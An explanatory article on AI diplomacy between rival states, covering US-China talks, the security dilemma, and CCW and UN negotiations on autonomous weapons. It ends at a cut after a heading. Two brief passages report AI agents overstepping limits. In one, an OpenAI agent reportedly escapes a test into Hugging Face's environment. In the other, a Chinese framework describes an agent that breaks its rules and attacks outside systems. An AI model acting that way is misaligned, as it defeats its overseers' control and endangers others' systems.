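# Diplomatic dialogue between rival states on AI: formats, confidence-building, crisis channels and norms

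## Why rival states talk about AI

Rival governments that often distrust one another meet to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and how to limit them. The most closely watched talks are between the United States and China, the two countries leading AI development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but then held no formal AI dialogue for more than two years, though Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. Other talks take place through the United Nations, at international summits and in private meetings of scientists and former officials. The US and Chinese governments talk despite US export controls on advanced chips and threats of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, partly for reasons that predate AI.

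### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for safety can end up less safe. Its rival sees the new weapons, cannot be sure what they are for, and arms in turn. The first state then takes this as proof of hostile intent. The political scientist John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in 1950. It can arise even when neither side wants a war. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that it is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and other states cannot tell which of the two a state is preparing for.

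Software that finds flaws in other software can be used to repair a system or to break into it. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the company withheld the model from the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes what followed. Anthropic set up a programme to help organisations harden their systems, which grew to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The company turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access, and in June the US government restricted foreign access by export-control order.

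Each of these steps was a precaution, but from Beijing's perspective they left a rival with a tool that might break into Chinese networks, and left Chinese defenders no way to test themselves against it. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing danger to the country's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

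*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. US officials, meanwhile, were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. Xiao, deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, fears a cycle of escalation that could wreck the talks. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which presents the views of several Chinese scholars, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the more each country seeks safety in a technological lead, the less safe both may become, unless they adopt common guardrails.

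But the dilemma accounts for only part of the rivalry. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's current five-year plan calls for taking the commanding heights of technology. Where two governments really do want the same prize, better information will not end the contest, because they have not misunderstood each other. Talks are much better at easing fears that come from uncertainty than fears that are justified.

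### Dangers that rivals share

Some AI dangers, such as those from faster military decisions, would hurt both countries regardless of which is ahead. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations and command and control among the military tasks to which AI can contribute. A system that turns sensor data into a recommendation within seconds leaves officers less time to question it. It also makes their conduct harder for an adversary to interpret. To understand why a fleet moved, the adversary must guess what the software recommended as well as what the admiral intended. A commander who trusts a false assessment can make a dangerous mistake even if no machine has authority over a weapon. The Chinese government listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military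 AI as early as 2021, in a position paper that Lonergan quotes.

An accident can also look like an attack. Xiao gives the examples of an erroneous warning, a misclassified object and a cyber action that nobody ordered. A rival state with little time and little trust could take any of these for deliberate hostility. A 2026 incident shows how this might start. During a test, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. Engineers contained it with help from an open-source model made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. The intrusion stayed between companies, but if the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have had to decide, probably within hours, whether to believe that it was a mistake. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260,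 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, includes a similar case, in which an agent breaks its rules to complete a legitimate task and attacks outside systems on its own initiative.

Rival states also talk about AI because terrorists and criminal groups, which answer to neither government, might use a powerful model to break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. China's 2025 version of the same framework raised the possibility that extremists could acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this kind of misuse as the main reason for the 2026 talks. Xiao considers it the most promising subject for early cooperation. That seems right as far as the aim goes, because the two states can both fear a third party without trusting each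 other.

### Dialogue, negotiation, confidence-building and arms control

People use "talks" for four activities that ask very different things of a government. In a dialogue the parties exchange information and views, and neither owes the other anything afterwards. The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the two governments announced in September 2026, is of this kind: its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is simply the Trump administration's official name for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records the executive order that replaced the older term, and the new one does not imply a machine beyond human ability.)

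In a negotiation, each side agrees to act on condition that the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a hypothetical bargain in which Washington would let China buy more powerful chips and China would restrict its open-source models in return.

Confidence-building measures, or CBMs, are usually voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. The AI example is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which China and the United States agreed to create in September 2026 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Lonergan argues that the September agreements are CBMs because they restrain neither country's AI and contain no means of enforcement or verification.

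Arms control agreements limit what the parties may build, hold or use, and often let them check on each other. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested aiming for some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on US capabilities, which would be a step toward one.

Much of the disagreement about the talks comes from confusing their different purposes. An exchange of testing methods looks worthless to someone who expected a treaty, and a government that suspects a hidden negotiation will send diplomats to guard its position when the talks need engineers. MacCarthy and Schonander want a plain dialogue among technical experts, with agreement on red lines left for later, if it comes at all. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom they cite, would have the two governments define red lines for cyber operations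 and autonomous military escalation as part of a crisis mechanism. Xiao proposes a more modest start than Triolo, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a statement that does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated when and where to announce this policy, which each held for its own reasons. The statement does not limit either country's weapons or provide for inspections, but it may still matter as a norm.

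Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks are between private experts only, who can speak more freely because what they say doesn't commit anyone. The unofficial tracks matter more for AI than for many older subjects because companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced models, while governments hold the power to decide. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

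A crisis channel, such as a hotline, is a standing line between named offices for urgent messages during a confrontation or an accident. A political norm is an expectation states share about how they should behave, but it is not legally binding. Customary international law is legally binding and arises without a treaty, when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires or permits it.

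### What each government means by AI risk

The values of the two governments are opposed, but over AI the opposition is fairly specific. They differ about what needs protecting.

The Trump administration worries mainly about who gets hold of powerful models, and it does not want safeguards to slow American companies down. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Bessent said the United States did not want to stifle innovation and that keeping its lead over China was "of utmost importance". He also intended to start from "US best practices, US values" and then spread the result to the rest of the world, according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management but opposed global rules that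 might stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Some in Washington go further and see Chinese AI itself as the danger. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and describes their cheap, downloadable models as a growing threat to US national security.

Chen's account of the risks starts with the Communist Party's hold on power. He put political, institutional and ideological security first among six dangers, and complained of hostile forces using AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation. The other five, in Martin's summary, are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, US technology controls and alleged monopolies, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and the effect of AI on military operations. This order of priorities is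 not new, as a party meeting that Xi chaired in May 2023 had already linked political security with the governance of AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023). The Chinese view also covers other risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the 2025 framework kept the party's focus on "information content risks" while adding weapons misuse and harm to the labour market.

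TC260's 2026 version, an official Chinese document, also classifies foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. Washington regards such controls as a safeguard, so this is another example of the security dilemma.

Critics in freer societies object to Beijing's use of the word "safety". Researchers writing in The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, conclude that the Chinese government's definition puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the official Chinese view are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. These are serious objections to adopting a common definition, but they do not show that Chinese officials are insincere about the other dangers, and some evidence suggests they are sincere. Chinese policymakers have been preparing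 for some of the same loss-of-control risks that worry US researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 asks in its preface whether self-improving AI could develop at a speed and in a direction beyond human control.

Neither government wants to slow AI development, which puts them closer on this point than their speeches suggest. Beijing has rejected calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen's article describes innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

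Two governments with different values can still share an interest if both rank the same outcome among the worst. American and Chinese officials would disagree about how a chatbot should answer a question on one-party rule, but neither group gains from an epidemic started by a sect or from missiles fired because of a software fault. The 2024 nuclear statement is based on a shared interest of this kind.

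The overlap in interests is smaller than it looks, because rivals can agree on what to avoid without agreeing on who should make the concessions. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, and once a model is public its maker can no longer enforce the safeguards. Stopping these releases would serve the common aim of keeping such models from terrorists, but it would also damage China's commercial strategy. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see a US request to stop as an indirect way of restraining Chinese competitiveness. The two sides may also interpret the same wording differently. The Chinese summary of the September 2026 meeting refers to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI". An American official may take this to mean malware, while Chen's list suggests that the phrase could also cover political speech.

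### The case for talking and the case against

Supporters of the talks mostly make a limited claim. Xiao does not expect them to end the competition, only to reduce misunderstanding and keep accidents from turning into crises. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that the two most powerful countries need some baseline relationship, though he wanted to see the details. If they are right, the history of older rivalries should contain cases in which contact helped a government read an ambiguous event correctly. That history may also show whether governments pick up the telephone in a crisis or only when relations are already good.

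Opponents of talks have several worries. Senator Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubts that China is a trustworthy partner and thinks the theft of intellectual property is likely. It is also unclear how much each side must reveal for an exchange on safety to be useful, and whether the same knowledge could help a rival build stronger systems. Bessent himself attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead, which raises the suspicion that China is talking in order to slow the United States down. Talks might also delay domestic rules or export controls, and they could lend legitimacy to a government that uses AI for surveillance and censorship. Perhaps the hardest worry to dismiss is that a promise nobody can verify may persuade one side to relax while the other carries on as before.

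There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. Cai supports cooperation but says that China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

### The main forums

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives the order of the 2026 leaders' meetings, which appear here with the other main venues.

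- Since 2017, Geneva: UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons
- February 2023, The Hague: first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, with later summits in Seoul (September 2024) and A Coruña (February 2026)
- Since October 2023, various cities: International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings of scientists
- November 2023, Bletchley Park: first AI Safety Summit, with successors in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026)
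- May 2024, Geneva: US-China intergovernmental meeting on AI
- November 2024: International Network of AI Safety Institutes, without China
- August 2025, New York: UN General Assembly resolution creating a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump-Xi meeting
- July 2026, Shanghai: World Artificial Intelligence Conference
- September 2026, Washington: Trump-Xi meeting
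- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump-Xi meeting during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit
- December 2026, Miami: G20 summit, with a further Trump-Xi meeting expected

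## How multilateral forums on AI are set up

A forum with a hundred or more members needs rules in advance, whereas two governments meeting alone can settle their procedure as they go. When some of the members are rivals, much depends on whether the rules let one of them block decisions that the other members support.

The longest-running AI forum is a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group deals with lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack a target without human intervention. It works by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. The UN General Assembly has a broader process on military AI and adopts its resolutions by majority vote. At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands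 and South Korea started, the host presents a declaration and each government decides whether to endorse it. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance covers civilian AI and does not negotiate a text.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it produces | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | 128 treaty members, with observers | Consensus | Reports to the treaty's members | Work continues to 2028, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty |
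| General Assembly process on military AI | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Resolutions, reports, informal exchanges | Still at the stage of discussion |
| REAIM summits | Governments, companies and researchers | Each government endorses or declines | Non-binding declarations | 35 endorsers in February 2026, without the US or China |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, companies, scientists and civil society | No negotiated text | Discussion and proposals | Second session due in New York in May 2027 |

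### The parts of a forum

A forum begins with a mandate, which creates it and sets what it may produce. In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this wording carefully crafted. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, and "elements" are only its parts, so states that wanted a ban and states that wanted no new law could both accept the task. The vague wording allowed three years of work on substance but left the main dispute for the end.

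The Global Dialogue's mandate avoids that dispute. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal space for exchanging practices and discussing scientific evidence, not for drafting treaties. Governments that fear binding commitments therefore have little reason to stay away, and no treaty text to block if they attend.

A forum's membership determines whose conduct its results could affect. The CCW's 128 members include the United States, Russia, China and India, which is the main reason diplomats tolerate its slow pace. The Global Dialogue includes every country, which matters to the 118 that, by Camelli and de Mooij's figures, have no part in other international initiatives on AI governance. Countries with equal seats still differ in capacity, and a ministry that can send only two people to Geneva is at a disadvantage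 when several paragraphs of a text change in an evening.

The chair's main power is to write the draft. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who led the expert group from 2024 to 2026, introduced a "rolling text", a single document that he combined from states' proposals and revised after each round. Delegations that disagreed then had to object to particular words, not just give a general speech. In den Bosch said the text moved delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical questions, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Rivals seldom accept each other's drafts, but they may accept one from a third country. At that meeting, Russia praised the chair's efforts even though the Netherlands is a US ally.

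In a consensus forum, an obstructive state can start blocking work as early as the agenda, because members have to agree even on what to discuss. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Its Ugandan president had volunteered on the understanding that the format would be short, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings. Delegates skipped the general debate and did little more than set dates for 2026, which was enough for the process to continue.

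An agenda can also leave out the hardest subject. The Global Dialogue's mandate covers only non-military AI, although many of the governments' worries about one another are military. Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, argued that avoiding security would push the most consequential conversations elsewhere, but that discussing only security would turn the dialogue into bargaining between blocs. Despite this mandate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised autonomous weapons at the opening.

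Companies and civil society groups bring knowledge that many governments lack. As observers, they can also report which state asked for a deletion, so a delegation that wants one has reason to prefer a closed meeting. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records an online meeting in January 2026 at which In den Bosch consulted observers on the rolling text. In the Global Dialogue, companies and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Six months of consultations before the first session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most of the other groups chose safety, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

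The last choice is the form of the result. Rivals accept a report or a declaration more easily than a treaty because ignoring it has fewer consequences, so their acceptance is also weaker evidence of what they will do. Governments will still fight hard over the wording of a nonbinding text, as they did with the expert group's.

### From mandate to agreed text

The group met formally for thirty days over three years, with many informal consultations in between. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) looked almost finished. Only the opening phrase, about the scope of the CCW, was still in square brackets, which mark wording that at least one state does not accept. The draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".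 States were to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and to ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

The text was still open to change despite the absence of brackets, because the draft's first lines set the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators use this rule so that a state can give way on one paragraph in the hope of gaining on another, and withdraw the concession if the bargain fails. It also lets any delegation reopen any paragraph as late as the last day.

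Support for the draft was growing. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW members among them. This narrow majority had no formal effect because the expert group does not vote.

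In March 2026 the chair, In den Bosch, conceded that states would miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a legally binding agreement, and said that consensus was hard to reach even on non-binding elements (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The final session opened on 31 August. The Washington Post later reconstructed its last day from documents and three people familiar with the talks, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relayed the account. In a meeting closed to civil society observers, with the UN's cameras off, American and Russian diplomats pressed for large deletions. They removed requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that humans review the targets an AI system has identified before a strike. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers working on the text, almost twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations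 could not keep up with the changes.

Other governments' statements support much of this. A week later Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute. France listed subjects missing from the final report, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to alter its mission. The December draft had covered both. Neither country named the states responsible, so the account of who they were depends on the Post's sources. The US delegate called the report a collective success and said the group had simply needed more time on some issues, including the review of modified systems.

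The need for consensus also changed wording that stayed in the text. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while the final report describes a combination "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning was the same and that the new phrase avoided terms they understood differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. Under the new wording, sensors and software might count as components merely because they could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to put them through legal review. Sari expects the underlying questions to return in any future negotiation.

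A state can join a consensus while recording limits on what it accepts. Before the adoption, Turkey put on record that it would accept the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations. In Turkey's view, the word "must" referred only to duties that each state already had, and the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty (the statement is in a UN transcript of the final day). Turkey's statement did not break the consensus, which requires only that nobody objects. In den Bosch then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a session continue past its deadline without formally doing so. The delegates reconvened at half past seven that evening and adopted the report on 4 September.

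The group had therefore fulfilled its mandate. In 2021 it could not even agree on how to describe its discussions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2026 it agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a statement that the law requires control and human judgement. It recommended that the CCW's members endorse these elements at their review conference, a larger meeting held about every five years, and decide there by consensus what the group should do next.

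### The review conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold supports a treaty, which may bias his account, but the wording changes he lists show how the consensus rule can weaken a majority's position.

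Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW, which already has five. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in brackets. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the text on the screen said "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the supporters of a treaty fell back to an instrument that would mix binding and voluntary parts but would presumably still be a protocol. Later they gave up the expectation that it would be a protocol.

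The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the members left it to the expert group to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026).

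News reports differ about who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the outcome to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American opposition. In Løvold's account, both countries weakened the text during the week and Russia made the final refusals, which suggests a division of labour, planned or not. Russia had already said at the September meeting that it had found no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions". The United States had asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, and for work on how existing law applies.

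China said little, though its delegate in September welcomed the report and hoped that consensus-based negotiations would lead to a "mutually acceptable mandate". An open vote would have forced China to take a position. Under consensus rules, a state can keep its position vague without losing anything when another power is certain to object, and outsiders then cannot tell whether it would have accepted the majority's text.

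The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to any negotiations. Some delegates took this for a tactic, but it could equally have been true. Under the consensus rule, a government has no reason to give its diplomats more flexible instructions.

### Votes and voluntary endorsements

The General Assembly can act without the consent of Russia or the United States. In November 2025 one of its committees backed a resolution that urged the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. The majority used its votes to press the CCW, which works by consensus, and chose not to start its own treaty process.

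The Assembly's separate work on military AI covers much more than autonomous weapons, including intelligence analysis and decision support. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored its first resolution on the subject, adopted in December 2024, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. A second resolution a year later provided for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. This work has not led to treaty negotiations so far. A vote puts each government's position on record, and one objection cannot stop the discussion, but a vote cannot make a rival take part in good faith.

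REAIM has neither a veto nor a vote. The host circulates a text, and the governments that like it add their names.

| Summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

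The three texts were not equally demanding, so the totals are an imperfect measure of falling support. The Hague declaration was a general call for responsible use. The A Coruña declaration had twenty principles that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. Reuters reported from the summit that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries press ahead. The US government had also changed since Seoul, which may explain the country's absence better than the declaration's content does.

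A government that refuses to endorse a text may still agree with some of its content. The Seoul declaration called for human control over actions critical to decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to sign it, but two months later Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle with Joe Biden. Beijing may have objected to the rest of the text, or to adopting a position drafted by a group of mostly Western-aligned states. In a forum with voluntary endorsement, a government cannot accept one paragraph without the others.

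### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part alongside companies, scientists and civil society. The plenaries covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. An independent scientific panel of forty members presented its first report. The panel made no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

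The United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI governance initiatives and make their rules easier to compare. Costa Rica suggested a minimum by 2027, including common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but expects it to help mainly countries outside the great-power contest, since it cannot bind the United States or China.

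Before the meeting, Komaitis wrote that nobody should expect consensus and that the test was whether governments remained willing to engage with one another. The meeting passed that test, but it was an easy one because no government had to concede anything. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which participants were mostly positive, though some found the exchanges abstract. The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, and its present mandate provides for only one more session.

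Meanwhile, the United States and China were building their own organisations. In June, ten new partners joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, bringing it to 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Forums that include all countries have to compete for attention with groups whose founders choose the agenda and can offer members something in return.

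### Consensus and coalitions

Critics of consensus can point to the November conference, where a few states blocked negotiations that a majority wanted. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Austria had warned in September that another mandate limited to discussion would settle none of the open issues. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if the members only renewed the old mandate.

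Yet some states that wanted a treaty defend the CCW, even though it has not produced one. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but, in the same speech, cautioned against moving the subject out of the CCW, arguing that multilateral diplomacy is strong because it brings all states together, whatever their security interests. South Korea thought that norms would be less practical and effective without the major states. India feared parallel sets of rules. An agreement only among states without advanced autonomous weapons would do little to solve the problem.

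In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons before armies had begun to use them widely, and in 2003 they agreed on rules for clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to both protocols, so consensus can produce law that rivals accept, at least when the weapon is not central to their plans. Autonomous weapons are central to those plans, which seems to explain the deadlock better than the consensus rule alone. Majority voting would have let supporters start negotiations, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to sign the resulting treaty.

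A stronger objection to the defence is that a state may attend because it has a veto. Russia opposes any new restriction, yet it calls the CCW the best possible platform and says that discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. A government that wants no rules will prefer the forum where it can block them, so its presence there is weak evidence that it is open to persuasion. The years to 2028 may give better evidence. The US delegate suggested that states voluntarily describe how they apply the law of war to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. If the United States and Russia do this, the forum will have produced something useful without a treaty. The case for patience will be very weak if they refuse even this voluntary step.

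States have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. After it failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a coalition negotiated its own treaty in 1997, and another coalition negotiated one on cluster munitions in 2008. Both coalitions quickly agreed on clear prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban held for a long time, but Al-Monitor notes that European states have recently withdrawn from it because of Russian threats. A coalition can create a strong rule among its members, but the rule will first disadvantage members that border a rival outside the coalition.

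The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is a looser coalition. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

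The Paris text has the same kind of qualifying phrases as the Geneva texts even though the rivals were absent, so they are not the only obstacle to strong commitments. The companies and governments that signed probably also wanted to keep their freedom. The advantage of the Paris text is that two leading American developers accepted it although their government stayed out. A coalition that includes companies can therefore reach part of a rival's industry without the rival's consent, but it has no similar way to reach the US or Russian armed forces.

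For autonomous weapons, there is also an option between the two. Panama pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 members that have said they are ready to negotiate would, in principle, be enough. A single state could then not block the start of negotiations, but it could probably still block their outcome, because the article requires any agreement to be reached with the full participation of the states present.

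Two proposals would bring states back into one process. On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the United Kingdom would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and adopts its joint statements by consensus.

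## The government talks between the United States and China

When two governments hold talks, nothing happens unless both agree. They have to decide which officials to send, which subjects to leave out and how much to publish. The United States and China made these choices differently at almost every meeting on AI between 2024 and 2026.

| Meeting | Who led | AI on the agenda | What the governments published |
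|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | AI risks, mainly military uses | Separate statements |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Opening a government dialogue on AI | Chinese confirmation; remarks by Bessent |
| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer; Vice-Premier He Lifeng | AI incidents, during a round of trade talks | Brief Chinese statements |
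| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | A White House fact sheet and a Chinese list of outcomes |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | AI risks and human control | A Chinese readout; a television interview with Bessent |

### Geneva and the two years after it

Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Biden administration's team in Geneva. The Chinese Foreign Ministry sent officials from its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese officials who dealt with politics and foreign policy, and say the conversation drifted from AI risks towards political and trade disputes. A diplomat responsible for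 the whole relationship with Washington will probably use such a meeting to raise whatever Beijing most wants from the Americans, and is unlikely to know how Chinese laboratories test a model.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American side more critically, as generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council who lacked technical expertise. The two descriptions are partly compatible. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, so they had more reason to know about AI than diplomats who cover North America, but neither represented an organisation that tests advanced models. If the Asia Society analysis is right, adding engineers to the Chinese delegation would still have left the American side short of technical expertise.

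Neither government gave the Geneva meeting to its arms control officials, although the State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, and China's Foreign Ministry has an arms control department that handles some AI questions. Asia Society treats the choice of department as a sign of how a government understands the problem. By that measure, Beijing saw the meeting as part of its general relations with the United States.

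The two governments published separate statements. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks had no second round. The Asia Society analysis links the end of the channel to its staffing, because the channel and Center's post both disappeared with the change of administration, and no agency with technical capacity and authority over advanced models had a stake in continuing the talks. But the change of president cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to meet again.

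At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A month later, in Munich, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

### From Beijing to New York

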